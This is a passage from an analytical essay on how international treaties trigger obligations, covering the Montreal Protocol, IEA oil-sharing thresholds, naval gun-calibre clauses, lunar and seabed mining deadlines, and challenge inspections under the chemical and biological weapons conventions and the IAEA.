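The two-thirds vote has always had a second condition. In 1987 the majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so a few large consumers could block a change. In 1990 the parties replaced this with separate majorities of the developing and the industrialised countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990). About 150 of today's 198 parties count as developing countries, enough to reach two-thirds on their own if everyone voted, but half of the fifty or so industrialised parties could still stop them. Under the old condition, industrialised countries would have lost almost all their voting weight as their share of consumption fell, because they gave up CFCs first.

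In practice the parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably helps them reach it, since a government that holds out alone knows the others could outvote it.

Each state's promise to obey whatever limits the parties later adopt is a dormant obligation, and no single state controls whether it takes effect. The review is not dormant, because its date is certain to arrive.

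### Two procedures at one meeting

Adjustments can tighten the limits only on chemicals that the Protocol already covers. Adding a chemical or a different kind of duty requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties used both procedures at their Ninth Meeting, in Montreal in September 1997. The Secretary-General's notice of 5 December, reproduced in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), started the six-month waiting period for the adjustments, which took effect on 5 June 1998. They included faster cuts in the pesticide methyl bromide. The amendment, which required governments to license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, needed twenty ratifications to take effect. It could have taken effect on 1 January 1999, but it did not have twenty by then and took effect that November. The United States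 ratified it in 2003 and China in 2010.

The Protocol gives states a commercial reason to accept amendments. Parties must ban trade in controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, and the London Amendment treats a state as outside the treaty for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. A country that does not accept an amendment can therefore lose suppliers or customers.

### From half to zero

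The parties tightened the CFC limits twice before the 50% cut agreed in 1987 was due. The table shows the limits for industrialised countries as reductions from the 1986 level.

| Meeting | First cut | Next cut | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from July 1993 | 50% from July 1998 | None agreed |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995 | 85% from 1997 | 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | None | 100% from 1996 |

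By July 1998 the limit had been zero for two and a half years, apart from uses that the parties agreed were essential, mainly asthma inhalers. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years but had to stop by 2010. The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance. A developing country that can't comply because this help is inadequate may say so, and the parties cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered its case.

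In 1989, before the London adjustments, the scientific panel reported that the 1987 limits were far too weak, because atmospheric chlorine would at least double during the next century even if every country obeyed them. The technology experts concluded the same year that countries could cut their use of the five CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. The London adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

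The next assessment, in 1991, found the first evidence of significant ozone loss over the populated middle latitudes in spring and summer, when more people are outdoors. The technology experts now thought that industrialised countries could give up almost all the controlled chemicals between 1995 and 1997. The Copenhagen meeting chose a date in that range.

### Did science or cheaper substitutes drive the cuts?

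The best evidence that science influenced decisions about CFCs comes from three weeks in March 1988. On 4 March DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, told American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over the Northern Hemisphere too, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. No substitute had become cheaper in the meantime. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in 1987, also gives science a central role in his history of the talks.

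DuPont had commercial reasons to change its mind, though. It had been researching substitutes since the 1970s and could expect to charge more for them once CFCs were gone. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that this strategy explains much of the company's behaviour. Some users also found that giving up CFCs cost less than they had expected. Several electronics manufacturers that had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning.

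Halons are perhaps better evidence for the importance of technology. In 1987 governments agreed only to freeze them, because they saw no good alternative to halons for fighting fires in aircraft and computer rooms. Experts on the technology panel then found that much of the halon was used in tests and training or lost to leaks, and that recycled stocks could supply the essential uses for years. The parties stopped new production in industrialised countries from 1994, two years before CFCs. Edward Parson, who wrote a detailed history of the Protocol, argues that this sort of technical advice did more than new findings about the atmosphere to speed up the cuts.

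These accounts are largely compatible. Without the findings of 1988 and 1989, governments would have had little reason to go beyond the 50% cut they had just agreed to, but the dates they chose closely follow the technology panel's estimates. The substitutes were also partly a result of the treaty, because companies invested in them expecting a ban. The next panel could then report that a faster ban was feasible.

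### Farmers and methyl bromide

Methyl bromide kills insects, weeds and fungi in soil, and farmers found it much harder to replace. In 1992 the parties agreed to add it to the Protocol and freeze its use, over resistance from Israel, a leading producer, and several developing countries. Adding a new chemical required an amendment. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* gives 1 January 1994 as the earliest date the amendment could take effect, if twenty parties had ratified it. Too few had, so it took effect that June.

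Once methyl bromide was on the list, the parties could change its controls by adjustment. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* contains the first schedule of cuts, from 1995, and the faster one from 1997. Both schedules measure industrialised countries' cuts against their 1991 consumption.

| Agreed in | 25% cut | 50% cut | 70% cut | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2001 | 2005 | None | 2010 |
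| 1997 | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 |

At the 1995 meeting, the parties also lowered the official estimate of how much ozone the chemical destroys from 0.7 to 0.6, on a scale where the most common CFCs score 1. They tightened the limits even though the new estimate was slightly less alarming, but still high.

The methyl bromide schedule never covered the fumigation of goods for quarantine and shipping. From 2005 it also let the parties permit "critical uses", and American strawberry and tomato growers wanted many of these exemptions. The parties could not agree on the exemptions in November 2003, so they held a special meeting the following March. They allowed the United States to use about 35% of its 1991 amount in 2005, when the ban was due to take effect, up from a limit of 30% in 2004. An environmental group later argued in an American court that the government had permitted more methyl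 bromide than the parties' decisions allowed. The court ruled in 2006 that those decisions were political commitments rather than law it could enforce.

The exemptions shrank as alternatives improved, and 2016 was the last year for which the United States requested one. But the case shows how a determined government can accept a binding schedule and then use the exemptions to recover much of what it gave up.

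### CFC-11 that nobody had reported

Governments report their own production and consumption each year, but illegally made CFCs will not appear in those figures. Atmospheric measurements provide a separate check. By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking it, but less each year.

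In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Within two months the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published interviews in which Chinese foam manufacturers admitted using the chemical.

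Matthew Rigby and colleagues then used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the gas. In 2019 they attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level.

This was a much better result than Europe got from its ruthenium measurements in 2017. Unlike the ruthenium release, these emissions continued for years, so the government could still stop them and scientists could collect thousands of readings. China could also blame private companies instead of a state nuclear complex. Even so, nobody published the evidence until about six years after the increase began. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the emissions, partly because large areas of the world have no station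 close enough to detect it. The parties never formally declared China in breach.

A similar gap now exists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that some chemical plants produce as waste. According to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, the parties argued about it at their 2025 meeting. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* considers the emissions above the reported amount a possible breach of the rules. In November 2026 the parties encouraged states to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them.

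### What an assessment cannot do

An assessment that finds serious ozone damage does not change the limits by itself. Under Article 2(9) the parties "may decide" to tighten them, and if they do nothing, the old schedule continues. This default worked well enough for CFCs because the most important governments wanted to act. If they had disagreed, the scientists could have reported growing damage every four years without creating any new duty.

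An adjustment also cannot fix every problem. The Protocol does not count a chemical as produced if a factory uses it up entirely as a raw material, or feedstock, for another chemical. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that the exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% of these feedstocks would escape. The 2022 scientific assessment had already found larger emissions than expected from CFCs used as feedstocks, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The exemption is part of the Protocol's definition of production, so removing it would probably require an amendment.

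Amending the protocol can take years, as it did for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry adopted HFCs to replace CFCs, and they don't destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The parties negotiated for seven years before they agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016 to control them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). HFC consumption was then growing by 10 to 15% a year, and even 10% annual growth nearly doubles consumption in seven years. The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, and 175 of the 198 parties have ratified it, so its limits don't bind the other 23.

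Governments spent most of the seven years disputing whether a treaty on ozone should cover a climate problem. India, for example, wanted to leave HFCs to the UN climate talks. Ratification caused little of the delay, since the amendment had its twenty ratifications more than a year before it took effect. A faster procedure for adding chemicals might not have settled the dispute, and states might have refused to join in 1987 if a majority could later regulate any industry it chose.

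### The 2026 meeting and assessment

The parties returned to Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. Their main decision was how much to give the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. The parties agreed on $695 million, or between 41% and 57% of the panel's estimate, and $335 million of that was left over from earlier years. The Protocol did not require them to accept the panel's figure. The Ozone Secretariat calls the amount adequate. A year earlier, the United States had argued that the previous budget was too high and that the fund would probably not approve much more than half of it. The large sum left over supports that argument to some extent.

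The latest complete assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue, according to WMO, the UN's weather agency. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of December, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). If a government wants to tighten the limits in response, its proposal must reach the other parties at least six months before the meeting that would adopt it.

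## Triggers set by a number or by technical feasibility

An ozone assessment does not change the parties' obligations until they agree to act on it. By contrast, under the 1974 Agreement on an International Energy Program, if members lose 7% of their oil supply, they must cut consumption and share the remaining oil unless they vote not to.

The founders of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the nuclear IAEA, had the 1973 oil crisis in mind. At that time, industrial countries could respond jointly only by unanimous decision, so one country could block a joint response. Under the agreement that created the IEA, its permanent staff, the Secretariat, would decide whether a shortage had reached the threshold for a joint response. According to the United Nations treaty series, the signatories applied the agreement provisionally from 18 November 1974. It entered into force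 in January 1976.

### A 7% loss of oil

The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), as last amended, compares the loss with average daily consumption over a "base period". This is the latest four quarters, with a delay of one quarter for collecting the data. A loss that members can reasonably expect counts as well as one that has already happened. There are three thresholds:

- If the group loses 7%, every member must cut its consumption by 7%, and sharing begins.
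- If the group loses 12%, the cut rises to 10%.
- If a single member loses more than 7%, it absorbs the first 7% and the others supply the rest.

Once the Secretariat reports that a loss has reached a threshold, members have about eight days to review the finding and another 15 to carry out the measures. Opponents can stop the measures only with the votes of about three-quarters of the members, holding at least 60% of the voting power. According to the IEA's own history, neither the United States nor the European Union's members as a group could have reached that majority alone.

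Suppose the group has two members, Norland and Sudland, that each consume 10 million barrels of oil a day. Norland produces half of its oil, and Sudland imports all of its oil. Exporters then cut Sudland's imports by 2 million barrels a day. The group has lost 10% of its normal supply of 20 million barrels a day, so each member has to reduce consumption by 7%.

| Million barrels a day | Norland | Sudland | Group |
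|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Supply after the embargo | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Consumption allowed after the 7% cut | 9.3 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| Share to come from emergency stocks | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Supply each is entitled to | 9.1 | 8.9 | 18 |
| Transfer | Gives 0.9 | Receives 0.9 | 0 |

Allowed consumption exceeds available supply by 0.6 million barrels a day, and the members draw the difference from their emergency stocks. Each must hold stocks in proportion to its net imports, so Sudland, which imports twice as much as Norland, contributes twice as much. Norland has 0.9 million more than its entitlement and must pass that amount to Sudland. Each ends up consuming 9.3 million, although the exporters targeted only one of them.

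The agreement therefore weakens an embargo against a single member, because members that still have oil have to give some of it up. GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* (1981), an audit for the US Congress, concluded that the United States would have to give up oil in most disruptions, because it produced over half of what it used.

The threshold is also abrupt. If Norland and Sudland each lost 0.65 million barrels a day, or 6.5%, neither would owe anything, but at 0.7 million each, both would have to make the full cut.

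### Sweden's request and the move to stock releases

Iran's oil exports almost stopped in December 1978, during its revolution. By the following spring, Sweden's supply had fallen by more than 7%, and in May 1979 the country asked the IEA to activate the threshold for a single member. If the Secretariat does not make a finding, a majority of the Governing Board, on which all members sit, must agree that the conditions exist. Sweden lacked enough support, and the Board asked the Secretariat to investigate further.

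The Secretariat blamed the shortage on a severe winter, technical problems, reduced deliveries from the Soviet Union, and Sweden's own price controls. According to GAO, it advised Sweden to raise its price ceilings. Several oil companies offered to help, and the shortage eased. When the IEA published its history in the mid-1990s, Sweden's request was still the only formal one any member had made.

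A loss above 7% had not been enough, because the other members also wanted to know what had caused it. In June 1980 the IEA's director, Ulf Lantzke, wrote to them that the system was meant for embargoes, wars and major natural disasters. It did not cover strikes, ordinary market fluctuations or brief shortages. The limit was sensible, because otherwise a government could create a shortage by holding prices down and then claim its neighbours' oil. But the Secretariat now had to judge the cause of a loss as well as its size.

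The group as a whole never came close to losing 7% of its oil supply in that crisis, yet world oil prices rose by 160%. The founders had based the trigger on supply, but much of the economic damage came from prices, which can soar when buyers panic over a smaller loss. In March 1979 the members agreed to reduce demand by about 5%, but the promise was not legally binding and set no amount for each country. GAO found that the agreement failed to prevent the crisis.

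In 1981 and 1984 the members adopted more flexible procedures, which centre on releasing oil from emergency stocks. The Board can use them in any serious disruption, even if the loss is below 7%, but it has to decide to act each time. According to the IEA's history, this gives up the "fail-safe" feature of the original system. The 7% rule is still in the agreement for the worst disruptions.

IEA members have released stocks together six times, in 1991, 2005, 2011, 2022 (twice) and 2026. The 2026 release came after war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, which the IEA (2026) called the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. On 11 March, eleven days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels. By mid-October they had released about 330 million and expected the total to exceed 400 million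 (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026). Their governments still held around 1.1 billion barrels (Xinhua, *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil*, 2026).

Each country still decided for itself whether to cut consumption. Winston (2026) reports that more than 115 countries, most of them outside the IEA, adopted measures such as energy conservation and price supports.

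The members' decision in March was probably about as fast as the automatic procedure would have been, so needing a vote did not delay them much. But releasing stocks is easier to agree on than measures that force a government to restrict its own consumers or send another country oil meant for them.

### Battleships and a rival outside the treaty

The London Naval Treaty of March 1936 set a numerical limit on gun calibre that would rise if a rival did not accept it. The United States, Britain and France signed the treaty after Japan had walked out of the negotiations. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. Under Article 4, as reproduced in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the calibre limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had not agreed to 14 inches by the time the new treaty entered into force, or by 1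 April 1937 at the latest.

Japan, a party to the Washington treaty, declined the 14-inch limit in March 1937. Every government could see whether Japan had agreed by the deadline, so nobody needed to inspect a shipyard or make a finding. The treaty containing the limit did not enter into force until that July, so the limit had lapsed before it bound anyone.

The date came too late for Britain, though, which had to order guns in 1936 to have its next battleships ready by 1940. Those ships kept 14-inch guns. The United States was building later and switched its North Carolina class to 16-inch guns.

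The tonnage limit had no such automatic clause, although the naval history site Navy General Board says many people believe it did. Instead, according to Academic.ru's *Second London Naval Treaty*, Article 25 let a party exceed the treaty's limits if another country authorised, built or acquired a larger ship. The existence of such a ship was much harder to establish because Japan kept its designs secret. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building ships above the limit. Japan refused, and the three governments treated the refusal as sufficient grounds for exceeding the limit. On 30 June they agreed on a new maximum of 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

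These clauses did not restrain Japan. It had started designing the *Yamato* before the treaty existed, and the threat that others might build 16-inch guns meant little to a navy planning larger ones. The clauses mainly let the three signatories adapt the treaty to an arms race they could not stop. They may still have restrained the signatories somewhat, since the United States designed its Iowa class around the 45,000-ton limit and Britain planned to stay at 40,000. Without a way to respond to Japan, the three might have refused any limit on size or abandoned the treaty in 1937. War broke out in 1939, leaving little time to find out how long the new limit would have lasted.

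### Rules for mining the Moon

Some duties begin when a technology becomes practical. Article 11(5) of the 1979 Moon Agreement, quoted in *UNISPACE +50* (2018), requires parties to establish an international regime to govern the exploitation of the Moon's natural resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".

The drafters had good reason to put off detailed rules, because in 1979 nobody knew which resources would be valuable or how to extract them. But the article doesn't define "feasible". A space agency might consider mining feasible once a machine can collect lunar soil, while an investor might wait until someone can sell the product at a profit. China brought back about 1.7 kilograms of lunar soil in 2020, which meets the first test only on a very generous reading and falls far short of the second.

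The words "about to" make the judgement harder because the parties must act on a forecast. If they act too early, they may write rules for the wrong industry. If they wait for proof, companies will already have invested and will lobby to protect their investments. The article doesn't specify who makes the forecast or what happens by default if the parties disagree, so the duty can remain inactive indefinitely without anyone formally refusing it.

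The duty is also weaker than it looks, because a regime requires a new negotiation and the states most likely to mine the Moon would not have to take part. A United Nations paper counted 18 ratifications in 2019, and Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A UN working group has discussed space resources since 2021, but the parties have not declared that the condition in Article 11(5) has been met.

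### Nauru and the seabed deadline

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, companies need approval from the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to mine the seabed beyond national waters. Under a 1994 agreement on implementing the convention, a state whose company intends to apply can require the ISA to finish its mining regulations within two years. The two years start when the state makes its request, so nobody has to forecast or decide whether mining is feasible.

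Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 8,000 people, gave notice on 25 June 2021, effective 9 July, according to *Two-year countdown for deep seabed mining* (2022). It was sponsoring a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm seeking to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor. The ISA's Council therefore had until 9 July 2023, but missed the deadline. Later that month it aimed for 2025 instead, which its chairman called "an indicative target", TerraDaily reports.

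The 1994 agreement has an unclear provision for a missed deadline. If an application is pending, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" it under the convention and whatever rules exist. This sounds like a duty to approve, but opponents of mining argue that a duty to consider an application must include the power to reject it. Mining Weekly's *Deep-sea mining authority targets 2025 for regulations* describes a Council divided over whether and how it had to act without environmental safeguards, while a growing number of states wanted a moratorium.

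The Council's 2025 session also ended without the regulations. By then The Metals Company had applied for permission under the law of the United States, which is not a party to the convention. In July 2026 the ISA's members discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea about the legal implications of activities outside the convention. Separate disputes over exploration contractors' obligations had already led to court cases and provisional orders, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

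Nauru's notice triggered the deadline and forced governments to spend more time on the regulations. The weakness was in the default that applied once the deadline passed. Snapback restored complete sanctions resolutions, whereas the seabed rule required the Council to process applications under regulations it had not finished. States that opposed mining could delay the regulations and then argue that any application should be rejected because the regulations were missing.

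### Does a precise number prevent disputes?

The gun-calibre clause is good evidence that a precise condition can prevent disputes, since the parties only had to check a date and whether Japan had agreed. The 7% oil threshold is less exact than it looks, because members have to estimate the loss before they can compare it with 7%.

Those estimates were poor when the IEA first needed them. GAO found that, from March 1979 to April 1980, monthly forecasts overestimated the available supply by 4.2% on average. With an error of that size, a true loss of 7% would look like a loss of about 3%. Some agencies used different standards, and some cargoes were counted twice or changed destination at sea. In October 1979 the IEA reported that the errors were too large for meaningful sharing in an emergency. It later called errors of 2 to 3% acceptable, although even these could hide a loss well above the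 threshold.

The trigger depends on the baseline as much as on the measurement, and a 1% difference in the baseline can decide whether the duty exists. Suppose a group now receives 18.7 million barrels a day. If it consumed 20 million a day in the base period, it has lost 6.5% and has no duty to share. If it consumed 20.2 million, it has lost 7.4% and must begin sharing.

A moving baseline can also hide a gradual loss. The IEA's base period moves except while emergency measures apply. If supply and consumption both fell by 5% a year, current supply would always be around 4% below the base period, and the group would never reach the threshold, even though it would have lost about 14% of its oil after three years. A fixed baseline would show this decline, but it would become less relevant as economies grew or used less oil for other reasons.

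Definitions can cause similar trouble. Members must hold emergency stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, but the IEA lets them count oil in pipelines and at the bottom of storage tanks, which refineries need for normal operations. The United States reported 153 days of stocks in 1976, but according to GAO, an American industry council concluded that only 23 of those days were true reserves. IEA officials told GAO that the broad definition was a political compromise.

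The World Bank's pandemic insurance had a comparable problem with its test for growth in cases. A threshold for AI research would likewise need a reliable measurement and an agreed baseline. Even so, a number leaves the parties a narrower question to argue about than "feasible" does, and better data can help answer it. For example, the IEA expanded its group of reporting oil companies from 33 to 48 and issued clearer instructions. The Moon Agreement's parties cannot improve their trigger in this way until they agree on what would count as evidence of feasibility.

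## Inspections and complaints that states rarely request

An accusation can activate a duty without any threshold or baseline. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a government that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which sends international inspectors to any site in that country within days. All 193 parties have agreed in advance to admit the inspectors, but no government has ever requested a challenge inspection.

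### From accusation to access

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of a breach can question it directly or through the Executive Council of 41 parties, and the other state has ten days to answer. The suspicious state can also skip this step and send an inspection request to the Council and to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The request must name the site, describe the suspected breach and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The Director-General checks only that the request is complete.

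The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and no member has a veto. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, so inaction favours the accuser, as it did under snapback.

An annex to the treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the rest of the timetable.

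| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The Director-General tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary that the accuser drew or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The team reaches the boundary and starts watching the exits |
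| 108 hours | The host lets the team inside |

The delay is longest if the host disputes the boundary, because the two sides can then negotiate for three days at the site. With the minimum notice, a host could have five days between learning of the inspection and letting the team in. While it waits, the team can take air and soil samples outside the boundary and check departing trucks, but it may not search people or their private cars as they leave. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

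Inside the site, the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see, under rules known as managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. It may also have the inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. These rules suit a search for nerve agent, which leaves traces on walls and pipes, but in an AI laboratory the evidence would be on the computers, which the rules allow the host to log off.

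Managed access was a compromise over secrecy. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, which the Soviet Union seemed certain to reject. When the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987, American officials began to worry about their own secret sites, and by 1991 the United States wanted more protection for the state being inspected.

After the inspection, the Council considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser abused that right, it may have to pay some of the costs.

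### Accusations without a request

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no state had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. Nor had any state requested the convention's other formal procedure, an investigation of alleged use. No request for either had become public by late November 2026.

States have made accusations without requesting inspections. In April 2025 the United States determined that Sudan had used chemical weapons in its civil war in 2024. Washington imposed sanctions and talked to Sudanese officials directly, according to the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026). Mauritania's *Note Verbale* (2025) asked the Council to help clarify the matter under the milder part of Article IX. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*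 reports that the United States imposed more sanctions in June 2026 and repeated the accusation in July, but still did not ask for inspectors.

The OPCW's staff cannot step in when states make no request. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says the staff has "no authority to act on its own initiative" over Sudan. WHO, by contrast, can pursue a rumour of disease without waiting for a government to complain.

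### Complaints about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Article V obliges the parties to consult one another about problems, and they later agreed that any party can call a formal meeting for this purpose. Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate.

Cuba called the first formal meeting in 1997. It accused the United States of dropping *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from an aircraft that crossed the island in October 1996. The Americans said the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner. The parties met in Geneva that August and sent written opinions afterwards. The British chairman reported in December that the parties could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because of the technical complexity and the time that had passed.

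Russia called the second meeting in 2022, months after it invaded Ukraine, and accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The meeting ended in September without agreement. In October Russia became the first state to lodge a complaint under Article VI, and proposed that the Security Council's fifteen members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

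Article VI has now been used, but it has never led to an investigation. The 2022 vote doesn't show how the Council would treat a well-supported complaint, because most members found Russia's evidence unconvincing and UN officials knew of no such programme. A more troubling case began in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised its suspicions with the Soviet Union, which blamed contaminated meat. The United States never took the matter to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

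Biological complaints fail by default, but that cannot fully explain why states have hardly made any, because they have also hardly requested chemical inspections, which go ahead by default.

### The inspection North Korea refused

If the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, considers a state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection of further sites under its agreement with that state, even if no other state has made an accusation.

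In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium, which can be used in bombs, only once, and had produced about 90 grams. The agency's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images also showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to store waste, and sampling it could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. On 9 February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested access to both sites.

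North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. The agency showed its board the satellite images, and on 25 February the board gave North Korea a month to comply. Instead, on 12 March, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, and in May the Council called on it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme but postponed the question of past production, and inspectors never examined the waste.

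The agency had found the discrepancy and requested a special inspection, so both the observer and the decider did their work. North Korea then refused to meet its obligation to allow the inspection, and the Council was unwilling to force it. Other governments could at least infer from the refusal that something was probably wrong. But the agency has not demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since, even when Syria stopped inspectors from returning to a suspected reactor site that Israel had bombed in 2007.

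### Why governments don't ask

An accuser may fear that the inspectors will find nothing. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks before a search in a Saudi port found none, and China demanded an apology. A guilty host could also use the days before access to empty a building. In January 2026 OPCW inspectors went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders. Syria's new government was generally cooperating with the inspectors, but officials told them that the cylinders had been removed from the base on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

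Chemical traces are harder to remove than cylinders. Samples from another Syrian site, visited in November 2025, contained signs of nerve agents almost a year after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. An accusing state should therefore worry less about inspectors finding nothing when it suspects a production plant than when it suspects a few portable munitions.

Governments may also want to protect their intelligence sources. Naming one building among hundreds can reveal that the information came from a satellite, an intercepted call or an employee. The Sudanese case fits this explanation. A Sudanese spokesman quoted by Sudan Tribune argued that a fair assessment required access to the information behind the accusation, and said Washington was willing to share it. But in June 2026 Sudan's UN ambassador complained that a year of talks had produced no evidence, according to Sudan Tribune (2026).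 The United States could impose sanctions under its own law without showing its evidence. Still, it let the IAEA use its satellite images against North Korea in 1993, so governments can set aside their concerns about secrecy when they care enough about a case.

A state that requests a challenge inspection has reason to fear one in return, because the accused state can file its own request. American law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security, which suggests that the United States takes this risk seriously. Even questions can prompt a response in kind. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and within days Russia sent questions back to several of them. But fear of retaliation can't explain why states with few secrets have never requested an inspection. It also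 seems a weak explanation for Ukraine, which is already fighting Russia and has invited the OPCW onto its own territory.

The best-documented explanation is that governments have easier options. The OPCW reports that states have asked for other kinds of mission instead. In a technical assistance visit, a government invites experts to its own territory, so it needs no access to the accused state and discloses only what it chooses. By March 2026 the OPCW had made three such visits to Ukraine and confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that the convention prohibits in warfare. Russia also requested a visit, in July 2025, to support its own accusations against Ukraine. It was still discussing the terms in November 2026, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

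These visits produce less than an inspection could. They can identify a chemical but don't establish who used it. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* supports Ukraine's request for help identifying perpetrators and notes that Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 breaches. The Director-General replied in March that setting up an independent system to identify perpetrators outside Syria would need a new decision by the member states.

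A visit to the victim's territory also can't uncover a secret factory in the accused state. The United States has said for years that Russia keeps an undeclared chemical weapons programme, and none of the easier alternatives to an inspection would give access to its laboratories. In February 2026 five European governments announced that Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison, had been killed with a toxin called epibatidine. They relied on samples from his body and sent their conclusion to the OPCW, but did not request an inspection in Russia. The easier alternatives therefore explain much of why states rarely request inspections when someone has used a chemical on the accuser's territory. For hidden programmes, the main reasons must be the other three explanations and the expectation that a determined host would refuse, as North Korea did.

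### Could an unused power still deter?

Defenders of challenge inspections can reply that the threat of an inspection may deter violations even if no state ever requests one. A government considering a secret plant has to take into account that inspectors could visit any site it chooses, and it may decide not to build.

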